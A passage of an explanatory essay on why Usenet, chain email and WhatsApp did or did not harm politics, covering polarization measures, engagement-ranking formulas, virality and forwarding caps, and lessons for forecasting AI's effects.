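# Why Some Online Platforms Harmed Politics and Others Did Not, and What This Means for Forecasting AI

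## What political harm means and how it can be traced to a platform's design

Online platforms are services on which members of the public post, read and share messages. They have existed since about 1980, and their political record is uneven. Usenet, a system of discussion groups that universities and companies carried on their computers before the Web existed, hosted furious arguments for years but did little measurable damage to political life. Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write, has a similar record. But researchers and journalists have linked Facebook, Twitter (X since 2023) and the messaging app WhatsApp to partisan hostility, false rumours and, in some countries, killings. It matters again whether design explains the difference and whether anyone could have predicted it, because people are now making similar forecasts about artificial intelligence.

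### Four outcomes

A platform is politically corrosive if it measurably raises partisan hostility, political violence or belief in political falsehoods, or lowers trust in legitimate institutions. The definition leaves out rudeness and wasted time, as well as disagreement over policy, which democracies need.

Political scientists call this kind of hostility affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing side as distinct from disagreement with its policies. They usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. If Anna gives her own party 80 and the other party 30, her gap is 50 points. If Ben gives his own party 60 and the other party 40, his gap is 20, and the average gap is 35. If Anna later lowers her rating of the other party to 20, the average rises to 40. It would rise just as much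 if she instead raised her rating of her own party to 90, so careful studies also report the two ratings separately.

In the United States, most of the change has come from ratings of the other side. The average rating of the opposing party in interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), an analysis on the political science website Good Authority. Ratings of people's own party have stayed fairly stable since the mid-1970s. Some of the fall since 1978 may come from a change in wording, because the survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and afterwards about the parties, which people tend to rate lower. People who fill in the form themselves also give ratings 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer. A low rating is not proof of hatred, since respondents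 may have party leaders in mind rather than their neighbours, as Good Authority points out. Countries with many parties need a different calculation because no single party is "the other side". *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* uses measures built for that case and puts every country's ratings on a common scale from 0 to 10.

The other three outcomes are harder to define or measure. To measure belief in falsehoods, researchers show people a false claim and ask whether it is true. Counting how many people saw the claim would not measure belief. Political violence is rare, so deaths and attacks give few data points, and many studies instead ask people whether they would support violence. Surveys also measure trust in institutions such as courts and election offices, but the word "legitimate" means that not every fall in trust counts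 as harm. For example, a platform has not been corrosive if it spreads true news of a bribed judge and trust in that court falls.

All four describe a society, and a service can be bad for its users without being bad for their society. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered what American volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. Affective polarization fell slightly, and so did the volunteers' ratings of their own experience on the platforms. The version that added news stories to the feed did well at reducing polarization but had the worst effect on experience. The opposite can also happen. Everyone in a family chat group may enjoy it and still pass along a rumour that gets a stranger beaten, even if the stranger doesn't own a phone.

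### Four features that might matter

Scale is the number of people who can reach one another through a service, which can differ from the number who use it. A million people reading the same page cannot speak to each other through it. On an open network of the same size, any two people can contact each other, which makes about 500 billion possible pairs.

Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement ranking orders posts by the engagement a model predicts they will get from a particular user; the older alternative, the chronological feed, lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. For each candidate post, the ranking system estimates the probability *p* that this user will take each kind of action. It multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, which the company sets, and adds up the results:

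score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(comment) × *p*(comment) + …

Take two posts, and let a like always have a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 1 | Score if a comment weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Attack on a politician | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The two posts swap places in the ranking once a comment counts for more than 3.75 likes, even though the posts and the user stay the same. The formula doesn't refer to politics or anger, so if a heavier comment weight favours angry posts, it does so because people comment on them more.

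Real systems follow this pattern with more terms. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram scores a few hundred posts at the last main stage each time someone opens the feed. The score is mainly a weighted sum of predicted actions, though the working version also multiplies some groups of terms together. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) describes a baseline model for LinkedIn's feed that combines the predicted chances of a like, comment, share, vote, click and long pause. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites weights from X's published code of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, and counting only likes and replies, the attack in the table scores about three times as high as the photo. A formula can also push posts down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its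 algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter gave a large negative weight to the predicted chance of a "not interested" click. The same analysis warns that platforms adjust their weights often, so any published set may soon be out of date. Facebook, for example, changed its weights several times.

The company's choice of weights depends on its goals, including revenue. Under the advertising model, a company offers a free service and sells advertisers access to its users' attention, often targeted using their data. Daily revenue is roughly the number of users, times the hours each spends, times the ads shown per hour, times the price per ad. A service with a million users who each spend half an hour a day, at 20 ads an hour and half a cent per ad, earns $50,000 a day. If users stay 10 percent longer, it earns another $5,000 a day with the same number of users and ads per hour.

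Chen and colleagues report that Instagram tunes its weights through live tests against a few top-level metrics, and that changes of the kind they study raise the number of sessions and daily active users across Meta's apps. Those two measures are similar to the first two terms in the revenue sum. Still, advertising and engagement ranking are separate features, since a subscription service could rank by engagement and a site full of ads could list posts by date. A calmer feed also need not reduce revenue. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the altered feeds cut active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but raised it on X by 0.32.

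Virality is spread in which each recipient can pass a message on to many others with almost no effort. It can be measured with the reproduction number from epidemiology, which here is the number of people who receive each share times the chance that a recipient shares the message again. If a share reaches 20 people and 4 percent of them pass it on, the number is 0.8. Each round is then smaller than the last, and a message with one original sender ends up with about five senders in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If 6 percent pass it on, the number is 1.2, and each round is larger than the last until few people are left who have not seen the message. Small changes near 1 therefore matter a great deal, which is why friction, meaning any step or limit that makes posting or passing on a message slower or harder, can have a large effect. Capping each share at five recipients would lower the number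 from 1.2 to 0.3.

### Three kinds of evidence

Facebook and Twitter acquired all four features, so it is hard to tell which of them, if any, did damage. Researchers have three main ways to investigate this, and each misses something.

A field experiment randomly assigns real users to different conditions while they use the real service. Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension, which either left their feeds alone or applied one of five alternative rankings over six months. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ only in their feeds. Across the five rankings combined, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, and a broader index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of an outcome among people, and it lets researchers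 compare effects across studies that use different scales. The effect is small, but 1.5 points is about as much as the gap grows in two and a half years in the United States, based on the same researchers' estimate of 0.6 points a year over four decades.

An experiment that alters only some users' feeds cannot detect an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose politicians learn that insults spread well on a platform and become more insulting everywhere, including on television. People with the altered feed and people with the ordinary one then live with the same politicians, so comparing the two groups misses the effect. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study. They expect a change to everyone's feed to have a larger effect than their experiment did, because friends and professional posters would adjust as well, but the experiment did not test this prediction.

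A natural experiment uses an event outside the researcher's control, such as an outage or a staged launch, that leaves some people with a service and others without it. Facebook, for example, opened to one college after another. Because whole colleges or towns get the service together, this kind of study can detect effects that spread from person to person. Its weakness is that the places that got the service first were not chosen at random. They may have been richer, younger or more political, and the researcher has to argue that such differences do not explain the result. This kind of study cannot detect changes that affect a whole country either.

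The simplest comparison measures the outcome before and after the platform arrives. It includes the platform's effects on everyone at once, but also the effects of everything else that happened in those years. If the American thermometer gap kept widening by 0.6 points a year, it would grow by six points in the decade after any launch, even if the new service had no effect.

### Judging old forecasts

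Tracing a harm back to a platform's design doesn't show whether people could have predicted it. The standard way to study that is retrospective technology assessment, which compares early forecasts about a technology with what happened. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool set the model for this method in a 1983 study of the telephone. He and his students searched official documents, trade publications, speeches and marketing literature, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) reports that they found 186 predictions spanning 65 years. Pool sorted these into predictions about a use of the telephone, a use and the social change it would cause, a social change that would follow from wide adoption, and everything else. The best forecasts came from people who considered both what the telephone could do and who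 would pay for it.

Book and Frontani then applied the scheme to 244 press predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. They did not mark the predictions right or wrong because most were too vague to check. This is a common and serious problem with the method, since a vague forecast is easy to read as correct. Pew's later work with the same method led it to survey experts directly in 2004.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the social effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy.

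Anyone who judges a platform in retrospect already knows what happened, which invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic demonstration. Students in Israel read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkas had won also gave that outcome a higher chance, 38.4 percent rather than 21.3. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as though they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

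Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures. In one of them, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but researchers can guard against it with little effort by working from dated documents and crediting a forecaster only with evidence that existed at the time. Tests of AI forecasters need the same precaution, because a language model's training data may include the outcome. *Hindcast* (2026) tests models on settled prediction-market questions as of an earlier date, and limits their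 searches to an archive frozen at that date.

### Dates of the platforms and features

The order of events matters for both tasks. Facebook existed for two years before it had a News Feed, and Twitter for a decade before it ranked its main feed by default, so these features could not have caused harms that appeared before them.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Usenet begins carrying discussion groups between universities in North Carolina |
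| 2001 | Wikipedia opens |
| 2004 | Facebook opens at Harvard |
| 2005 | YouTube opens |
| 2006 | Twitter opens; Facebook introduces the News Feed |
| 2009 | WhatsApp launches; Facebook adds the Like button and Twitter the retweet button |
| 2016 | Twitter begins ranking its main feed by default |

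## Usenet: open political discussion without ranking or advertising

By the early 1990s Usenet had thousands of discussion groups and millions of readers, without engagement ranking or advertising revenue.

### How messages travelled

Three graduate students in North Carolina, Tom Truscott, Jim Ellis and Steven Bellovin, designed Usenet in 1979. Bellovin (2024) recalls in *Netnews* that they wanted to share technical help, local announcements and notices of used cars for sale between computers at different universities. Users posted messages, called articles, to newsgroups on named topics, such as sci.crypt for cryptography. The user's computer passed each article to neighbouring computers, at first over ordinary telephone lines, and those passed it to their neighbours until every site that carried the group had a copy. Each article included a unique identifier, so that computers could discard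 duplicates, and a list of the sites it had already passed through, so that it wasn't sent back to them. Bellovin expected one or two articles a day from at most 100 sites.

Usenet copied articles in the same way whatever they said, so an insult and a seminar notice reached the same computers. Readers did not need to pass an article on, so its reach did not depend on how they reacted to it. Reactions did affect what readers found inside a group, because a provocative article could start a long thread of replies. But everyone who opened the group at the same site could choose from the same articles, and no software predicted which ones a particular person would answer.

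Salzenberg (1999) wrote in *What is Usenet?*, a guide for new users, that "no person or group has authority over Usenet as a whole." Instead, the administrator of each site chose which groups it carried, and in moderated groups a moderator approved or rejected articles before they appeared. Readers could also keep a killfile, a list of authors or subjects for their own software to hide. Custom kept advertising to a minimum outside groups meant for business. The owners of the computers, mostly companies by the late 1990s, paid to store and transmit the articles.

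The administrators of the busiest sites had more influence than the rest. *UseNet and Democratization* (Ford, 2026) reports that in 1987 they reorganized the newsgroups and put contentious subjects under the heading "talk", which many sites declined to carry. They also refused proposals for groups on sex and recreational drugs. Two users responded by creating a separate heading, "alt", where anyone could start a group without a vote, and persuaded enough sites to carry it. An administrator could therefore keep a subject off one site but not off the network.

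In the early years most users got their accounts through a university or an employer, which gave them a reason to behave. When Bellovin joined Bell Labs, less than three years after Usenet began, a manager three levels above him greeted him by mentioning his "flames", the network's word for angry messages. This pressure did not stop everyone, and Bellovin remembers a neo-Nazi who posted to various groups before the late 1980s.

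### What researchers found in the political groups

Four studies give different pictures of political newsgroups. *Rhetoric, civility, and community* (Benson, 1996) examines how people argued. *Virtual sounding boards* (Wilhelm, 1998) examines whether their exchanges amounted to democratic deliberation. *Democracy online* (Papacharissi, 2004) counts rude and undemocratic messages, and *Debate, Division, and Diversity* (Kelly, Fisher and Smith, 2005) maps who replied to whom.

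| Study | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Benson | Debates on Usenet | Insults and attempts to humiliate opponents, but also close attention to their arguments |
| Wilhelm | Random sample of messages from political groups | Short-lived conversations, usually among like-minded people |
| Papacharissi | 268 messages from 20 threads in 10 groups | 22 percent impolite, 14.2 percent uncivil |
| Kelly and colleagues | Replies among the most regular authors in 8 groups, November 2003 | Most replies went to opponents |

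Wilhelm's findings and those of Kelly and colleagues contradict each other most directly, and the likeliest reason is that Wilhelm sampled messages at random while Kelly and colleagues selected authors. Kelly and colleagues argue that random sampling gives too much weight to cursory messages and misses the long exchanges between people who know each other's views. They chose between 21 and 40 authors in each group, mainly those active on the most days, and read more than 16,000 messages to classify the authors' positions. In alt.politics.bush, the largest group, only three of the pairs linked by at least nine replies joined two left-wing authors, and only one joined two right-wing authors. All the many other links among left- and right-wing authors were between opposing sides.

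Some replies to opponents could happen by chance. In the abortion group, 77 percent of the regular authors were pro-choice, so a pro-life author who replied at random would mostly reach opponents. Kelly and colleagues accounted for this and found that authors still replied to opponents more often than chance would predict. The immigration group was a partial exception. Only two of its regulars defended the status quo on immigration, and more than half opposed Mexican immigrants on racial or cultural grounds.

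This method covers only regulars, who were a small minority. The 40 authors studied in alt.politics.bush were about 1 percent of the people who posted there that month, and they wrote about a sixth of the messages. The other 99 percent may have behaved more as Wilhelm described. Kelly and colleagues also measured replies only within groups, so they could not detect people sorting themselves into different groups, as one observer noticed in 1996 with separate Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian newsgroups. The two samples were at least five years apart, so the groups may have changed.

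A later study of a web forum supports Kelly and colleagues. In *The Organizational Principles of Online Political Discussion*, Liang (2014) analysed more than 175,000 replies on debatepolitics.com, which requires members to state their political leaning. Members tended to reply to people with different politics, even after Liang accounted for shared interests, the popularity of some members and the tendency to reply to whoever has just replied to you. This may not hold on other sites, because people who join a debate forum presumably want to argue, and the moderators there delete abuse. Liang also distinguishes the people a user replies to from the material the user is exposed to, so someone can argue with opponents and still get all their news from their own side.

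Papacharissi distinguishes bad manners from violations of democratic values. A message was impolite if it contained, for example, name-calling, vulgarity or sarcasm. It was uncivil if it threatened democracy or other people's rights, or assigned someone a stereotype. One participant posted a long manifesto for white supremacy without any rude words, which made it uncivil but polite. Of the 268 messages, 80 (30 percent) were impolite, uncivil or both. People often apologized for being rude but never for being uncivil. The sample is small, and it comes from around the time of the Kosovo war, which several threads were about. (The paper's abstract mentions 287 threads, but the method section describes 20.) The definition of incivility is also broad, since even "liberal" could count as a stereotype.

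All four studies describe messages, so they give only indirect evidence on outcomes such as affective polarization. A reply to an opponent does not show that the person who wrote it came to dislike opponents less. Kelly and colleagues noticed some users who respected their best adversaries and others who thought their adversaries were evil. To find out whether Usenet raised affective polarization, researchers would have had to survey users before and after they joined and compare them with similar people who did not join.

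### The case of "Serdar Argic"

In the early 1990s an account under the name Serdar Argic flooded newsgroups with messages denying the Armenian genocide, the Ottoman Empire's mass killing of Armenians that began in 1915, and claiming that Armenians had massacred Turks instead. After a user suggested that everyone add Argic to their killfiles, the account replied on 21 November 1992 with *He's got the clue !* (Argic, 1992), which consisted mostly of long quotations about an Armenian rebellion and was posted to seven newsgroups.

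Most of what is known about the case comes from other users' recollections, reprinted in Armeniapedia's *Serdar Argic*. The account answered almost any message that mentioned Turkey or Armenia with a personal insult followed by an essay. Users concluded that it was a program, partly because it also answered messages about Thanksgiving turkey. Arguing with it produced more essays. It posted so much that ordinary conversation in soc.history, the main history group, almost died out.

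Users first complained to the administrator of the offender's site, the usual remedy. The site, zuma, seemed to have only one user, who was also its administrator. It connected through another site, anatolia, whose owner did not help either. Anatolia connected through UUNET, a large commercial carrier, which was reluctant to take responsibility for a site that was not its direct customer. UUNET also had a business reason to carry everything. Salzenberg notes that it charged by the minute and that refusing messages because of their content might have put its legal status at risk.

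Many users then learned to protect themselves with killfiles. Others founded soc.history.moderated, where a moderator could reject the program's articles, and alt.cancel.bots, which carried instructions to delete them at any site that subscribed. The flood stopped in April 1994, about 17 months after the message to the seven groups. A UUNET representative said that anatolia had not been on its network since that month, but accounts differ on why. Some users guessed that UUNET had cut off the site, while someone claimed anonymously in 2001 that the United States had cancelled the operator's visa. Nobody has proved who wrote the program.

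This harm happened without engagement ranking. Posting cost almost nothing, and one person could wreck a discussion for thousands. The campaign damaged the discussion, but there is no sign that it persuaded many readers. Users mocked the messages, wrote parodies and sold a commemorative T-shirt.

### The arrival of AOL's users

Each September, new students joined Usenet and broke its customs, then learned them from older users within weeks. In September 1993 the commercial online service AOL began a trial connection to Usenet, and in March 1994 it opened access to all of its roughly one million subscribers. Newcomers then arrived continuously, and older users called the period "Eternal September".

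*The Making of an Underclass AOL*, a chapter of Wendy Grossman's book *net.wars*, describes a conflict in alt.best.of.internet, a Usenet group for reposting good messages from elsewhere. The group's rules forbade original messages, but AOL put it at the top of a list of groups for new users to try, so thousands of people arrived and said hello. Existing users replied with abuse, which took up more space than the greetings.

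One user, Edward Reid, traced much of the trouble to AOL's software. The program confused private replies with public ones and made it hard to find a group's rules. AOL also charged $3.50 an hour and offered no way to write Usenet messages offline, so users had a reason to write quickly. AOL fixed most of these faults over the next two years, but the prejudice against AOL users lasted. In late 1995 a woman posted a blank message to an unfamiliar newsgroup from an ordinary internet address and received offers of help, along with a couple of jokes. A week later she posted another from an AOL address, and the same people abused her. This was a test by one person in one group, but it suggests that regulars were reacting to the address as well as to bad behaviour.

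Usenet declined in the years that followed. Ford mainly blames spam, starting with an advertisement that two Arizona lawyers sent to about 6,000 newsgroups in April 1994. Ford admits that this judgement rests on personal experience. Bellovin emphasizes easier alternatives, such as AOL and web chatrooms, and message volumes that had grown too large for most sites to handle.

### Why the damage stayed small

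Usenet may have done little political harm, or its harm may have been too small to measure. Suppose that two million of the roughly 190 million American adults in the mid-1990s read its political groups, and that this widened each reader's feeling-thermometer gap by 10 points. The effect on those readers would be large, but the national average would rise by only about 0.1 points, compared with a long-term increase of 0.6 points a year. No national survey could have detected so small a change.

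Usenet's users were also unusual. Papacharissi came across only five messages signed by women. Ford argues that a small group of similar people who recognize one another can govern itself by custom, and that Usenet lost this advantage when it opened up. AOL's arrival partly tests how much the political groups depended on those customs. Papacharissi's and Kelly and colleagues' samples both come from years after 1994, and they still show mostly civil messages and plenty of argument across party lines, so the old customs were probably not the only thing keeping the groups tolerable. But no earlier study used the same measures, so we can't tell whether the groups got worse. Even after 1994, their readers were a small part of the population.

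The lack of amplification is a plausible explanation but an untested one, because nobody ran a version of Usenet with engagement ranking. Attention was very unequal even without ranking. Scientific American's *Small Group of People Dominate Some Internet Discussions* reports that Itai Himelboim examined eight million messages from 35 political and philosophical newsgroups over six years. Half of all replies went to 2 percent of the people who started threads, and the concentration was greater in larger groups. Sixty percent of the posts by that 2 percent were material taken from traditional news sources such as the *New York Times*, so readers were choosing to give much of their attention to people who passed on news reports.

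The evidence for local control is more direct. Soc.history and soc.history.moderated covered the same subject during the same flood of messages, and neither had ranking or advertising. The main difference was that soc.history.moderated had a moderator who could reject messages. Users founded it because soc.history had become unusable. Moderation could therefore protect a conversation, though it did not stop the flood at its source. This comparison does not show whether moderation reduced hostility in society.

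Usenet's small size is enough to explain why it did no measurable political damage, whether or not the other two explanations are also true. Its record is therefore weak evidence that a network used by most of a country would be safe without ranking or advertising. It is better evidence against the fear that people who can choose whom they talk to online will talk only to those who agree with them, since the regulars in most of these groups looked for opponents.

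## Chain email and WhatsApp: political messages forwarded by hand

Usenet's computers passed articles on automatically, but a chain email or WhatsApp message reaches new people only if a recipient forwards it. Neither email nor WhatsApp orders messages by predicted engagement. Free email services showed ads beside the inbox and WhatsApp kept ads out of its chats, but advertising did not determine which messages people received on either. Chain email and WhatsApp are therefore good cases for testing whether virality can do political damage without ranking or advertising.

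The two differ mainly in how easily a message travels and who can see it.

| | Chain email, about 2008 | WhatsApp, about 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Addresses the sender picks | Single contacts, or groups of up to 256 people |
| Effort per forward | Choosing the addresses | A few taps |
| Where people read it | Mostly on computers | On phones |
| What outsiders can see | Email companies can scan messages, and copies often show earlier senders | Encryption hides the content even from WhatsApp, and copies do not show who wrote them |

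In poorer countries, WhatsApp reached many more people than email because it runs on phones. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, notes that the app needs little data and that people who cannot read can use it to send voice recordings, photos and videos. More than 500 million Indians use it.

### Email rumours in the 2008 US election

R. Kelly Garrett, a communication researcher, surveyed 600 Americans by telephone in the two weeks after the 2008 presidential election. According to Ohio State University, Garrett's employer at the time, 53 percent had received campaign news in emails from friends and family. A Pew survey in 2007 had put the figure at 16 percent, though there was less campaign news to send a year before the vote.

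Few respondents believed the rumours they had heard about Barack Obama and John McCain, and using the internet did not in general make people more likely to believe them. But people were much more likely to believe false rumours that came in emails from friends and family, according to Ohio State University's account of Garrett's analysis. Garrett's explanation is that people are wary of what they read on websites but trust messages from people they know.

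Shared politics could produce the same pattern. Respondents believed negative rumours about the other party's candidate more readily than rumours about their own. Friends and relatives often support the same party, so their emails would mostly contain rumours the recipient was already inclined to believe. Respondents who believed a rumour about a candidate were also less likely to vote for that candidate, even after allowing for party. But a survey taken once, after the vote, cannot show whether the rumour changed the vote or whether people who had already rejected a candidate were more inclined to believe negative rumours about them.

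### India and Brazil in 2018

In 2018 false warnings about child kidnappers spread through India on WhatsApp, and mobs killed people they mistook for kidnappers. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported in July that rumours had contributed to roughly a dozen deaths since May. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) reports more than two dozen deaths, and Time reported in January 2019 that dozens had died.

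It is well established that the false warnings circulated on WhatsApp and that people died in attacks linked to them. It is unknown how many of the victims would have lived without the app. Rumours about kidnappers can also spread by word of mouth, and the counts come from news reports of attacks in which WhatsApp played a part, without comparing places where many people had the app with places where few did. Still, a false warning that reaches hundreds of phones in one evening leaves little time to check it, so the app plausibly made some of the attacks more likely.

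In Brazil, the concern was the October 2018 election, in which Jair Bolsonaro defeated Fernando Haddad. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues collected 416,000 images posted to 414 public political groups around the vote. They cite a fact-checking agency that examined 61 of the most shared images in such groups and found only 10 percent true. Twenty-four newsrooms also jointly ran a tipline, Comprova, where the public could send doubtful messages. Burgos's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* describes the typical message as a real photo of ballot boxes, presented out of context as evidence of fraud against Bolsonaro, with a request to pass it on.

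WhatsApp replied that such groups were not typical. Daniels, the company's vice president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that over 90 percent of messages in Brazil went from one person to another and that most groups had about six members. Both descriptions can be true, because Melo and colleagues chose public groups devoted to politics and people sent Comprova only messages they already doubted, so neither sample shows what an ordinary user received. But Melo and colleagues also cited a survey which found that 58 percent of Brazilian users belonged to groups that included people they did not know, and 18 percent to groups that discussed politics. None of these sources measured whether the messages changed votes.

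### Experiments before elections

Researchers can't ethically send people false rumours to study the effects, and few Brazilians could do without WhatsApp for a month. Researchers have therefore run field experiments in which they paid people to use it less.

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group was asked to turn off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio and not to open such files. After the vote, participants looked at four true and four false headlines and reported which they had seen and which they believed. The group that avoided media files remembered fewer of the false headlines, by 0.38 standard deviations according to a summary by CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media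 and Politics, and somewhat fewer of the true ones. Avoiding the files did not change how accurately people judged the headlines or how they felt about the other candidate's voters.

Those averages combine opposite results for two groups of users. People who had received political content several times a day became better at recognizing false rumours, while people who had rarely received it became worse. Differences between subgroups in a sample of this size can easily arise by chance. In *Deactivation Experiments*, Ventura and Tucker (2025) themselves describe the study as having low statistical power.

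Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, therefore ran a larger version before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, one group avoided media files and another limited its WhatsApp use to 10 minutes a day according to the preprint, or 5 according to the slides. Both treatments reduced exposure to falsehoods and uncivil political talk, but participants also kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not shift, though they reported feeling better.

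Carney tested the opposite, adding political messages. Before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, Carney recruited 3,056 WhatsApp users and offered each a link to a group run by one of the two main parties. Carney randomly assigned those who clicked to the party's real group, a copy that carried only the party officials' posts, or no group. Members of the real groups scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on a test of telling true news from false. Moderates' ratings of the group's party rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but dislike of the other side did not increase.

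Most of the influence came from ordinary members. The real groups received an average of 113 posts a day, only seven of them from party officials, and the officials' posts alone had no significant effect. Members probably didn't know one another, so the influence didn't depend on the kind of friendship Garrett emphasized. A panel survey in Brazil, *Don't Talk to Strangers?* (2025), also linked membership of groups with strangers to false beliefs about COVID-19, although people who already held such beliefs may have sought those groups out. Carney (2022) notes in *How does social media influence democracy?* that Tamil Nadu's main parties grew out of the same movement, so party groups may be more divisive elsewhere.

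In all the experiments, changing people's WhatsApp use for a few weeks had little effect on partisan hostility. The experiments are much weaker evidence about mob violence, because an attack needs only a few people in one place. If a month of rumours made one user in 10,000 willing to join a mob, a sample of 2,220 would probably include no such person, but there would be 50,000 among 500 million users.

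### The forwarding limits

WhatsApp responded to the killings in India by making messages harder to forward. The dates come from its own announcements, starting with *More changes to forwarding* (2018).

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | Up to 256 chats at once |
| 19 July 2018 | 20 chats at once, but 5 in India, where WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside media |
| 21 January 2019 | 5 chats at once everywhere |
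| 7 April 2020 | One chat at a time for messages already forwarded many times, and 5 for the rest |

A message counts as forwarded many times after about five forwards, and WhatsApp has marked such messages with a double arrow since 2019. The caps slow people down but apply only to each act of forwarding, so a user can still reach 15 chats by forwarding a message three times.

The reproduction number, which is the number of new senders each sender produces, shows how much a forwarding cap can achieve. If a sender forwards a message to as many chats as the cap allows, the number of people reached is the cap times the number of other people in each chat. The table uses an assumed forwarding rate of 6 percent for those people.

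| Cap | Chats with one other person | Groups with 10 others | Groups with 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 1.2 | 12 | 120 |
| 5 chats | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 chat | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6 |

Cutting the limit from 20 chats to 5 brings the number below 1 when people forward to individuals. In groups with ten other members, only the one-chat cap does so, and in groups with 100 others even that cap fails. The numbers for groups are too high for real life, since many people would receive the same message twice and members of large groups may forward less. But the pattern explains why Daniels's figures were only partly reassuring, since a cap works well in the small, private chats that make up most of WhatsApp but badly in large political groups, which averaged 94 members in Carney's study.

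Melo and colleagues simulated forwarding caps of 256, 20 and 5 on the real networks of public groups they had found in Brazil, India and Indonesia. One user starts with a false message. At each step, people who have seen it may forward it to as many groups as the cap allows, and everyone in those groups then sees it. Low caps slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more but did not stop highly viral messages. In the basic model users never lose interest, so a cap could only delay a message. When messages had a limited life, one that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half the users under a cap of 5. The delay has some value, since 80 percent of the images the researchers tracked disappeared within two days and fact-checkers need time to respond. They did not test the one-chat cap, which came later.

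WhatsApp reported larger effects on ordinary use. It said the earlier caps reduced all forwarding by 25 percent worldwide, and The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported that the one-chat rule reduced highly forwarded messages by 70 percent. Both figures are the company's own counts of the behaviour it had restricted, so they leave out people who copied the text into a new message, and they do not measure belief or violence. WhatsApp also ran newspaper advertisements in India about false news, as the German broadcaster DW reported, so it would be hard to credit any later fall in killings to the caps alone.

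Liu and colleagues studied messages that still circulated after all the caps were in place. Between October 2023 and June 2024, 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated messages from 5,953 groups with a median of 104 members. About three quarters of the messages had never been forwarded, and about 1.5 percent had been forwarded five times or more. A fact-checker read 2,019 of the highly forwarded items and classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda.

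The researchers then estimated each message's path between groups from the times at which it appeared. A group that passed on misinformation sent it to an estimated 3.68 further groups on average, compared with 2.85 for unclassified messages. This gap overstates misinformation's advantage, because the fact-checker looked only at items that had already spread widely. Harmless items that had spread just as widely went to 3.47 further groups, only slightly fewer than misinformation. The estimates also rest on a sample of perhaps 2 percent of the groups. They leave out groups where a message stopped, so they are not reproduction numbers.

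Forwarding is also no longer the only way to reach many people at once. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation asked WhatsApp to limit broadcast lists to 50 people and switch off Communities, a feature that joins groups together, around elections. Parties had found a simpler method by then, which was to create thousands of separate groups, as the two in Tamil Nadu did.

### Virality without ranking or advertising

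Political falsehoods have spread widely on WhatsApp, even though its chats have no engagement ranking or advertising. People chose to pass them on, sometimes with help from party volunteers and automated accounts. A reform that only removed ranking or advertising from other platforms would therefore still let falsehoods spread this way.

Virality alone does not explain the killings. Email had no comparable cap on recipients, yet the emailed rumours of 2008 did not lead to a similar wave of attacks. Cheap phones and large groups may account for part of the difference, but India in 2018 also differed from the United States in 2008 in its policing and local tensions. WhatsApp is also a main messaging app in Germany and Spain, where no such wave occurred. The same design seems far more dangerous where people already fear strangers and do not expect the police to protect them.

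## Wikipedia: mass readership without advertising or a personal feed

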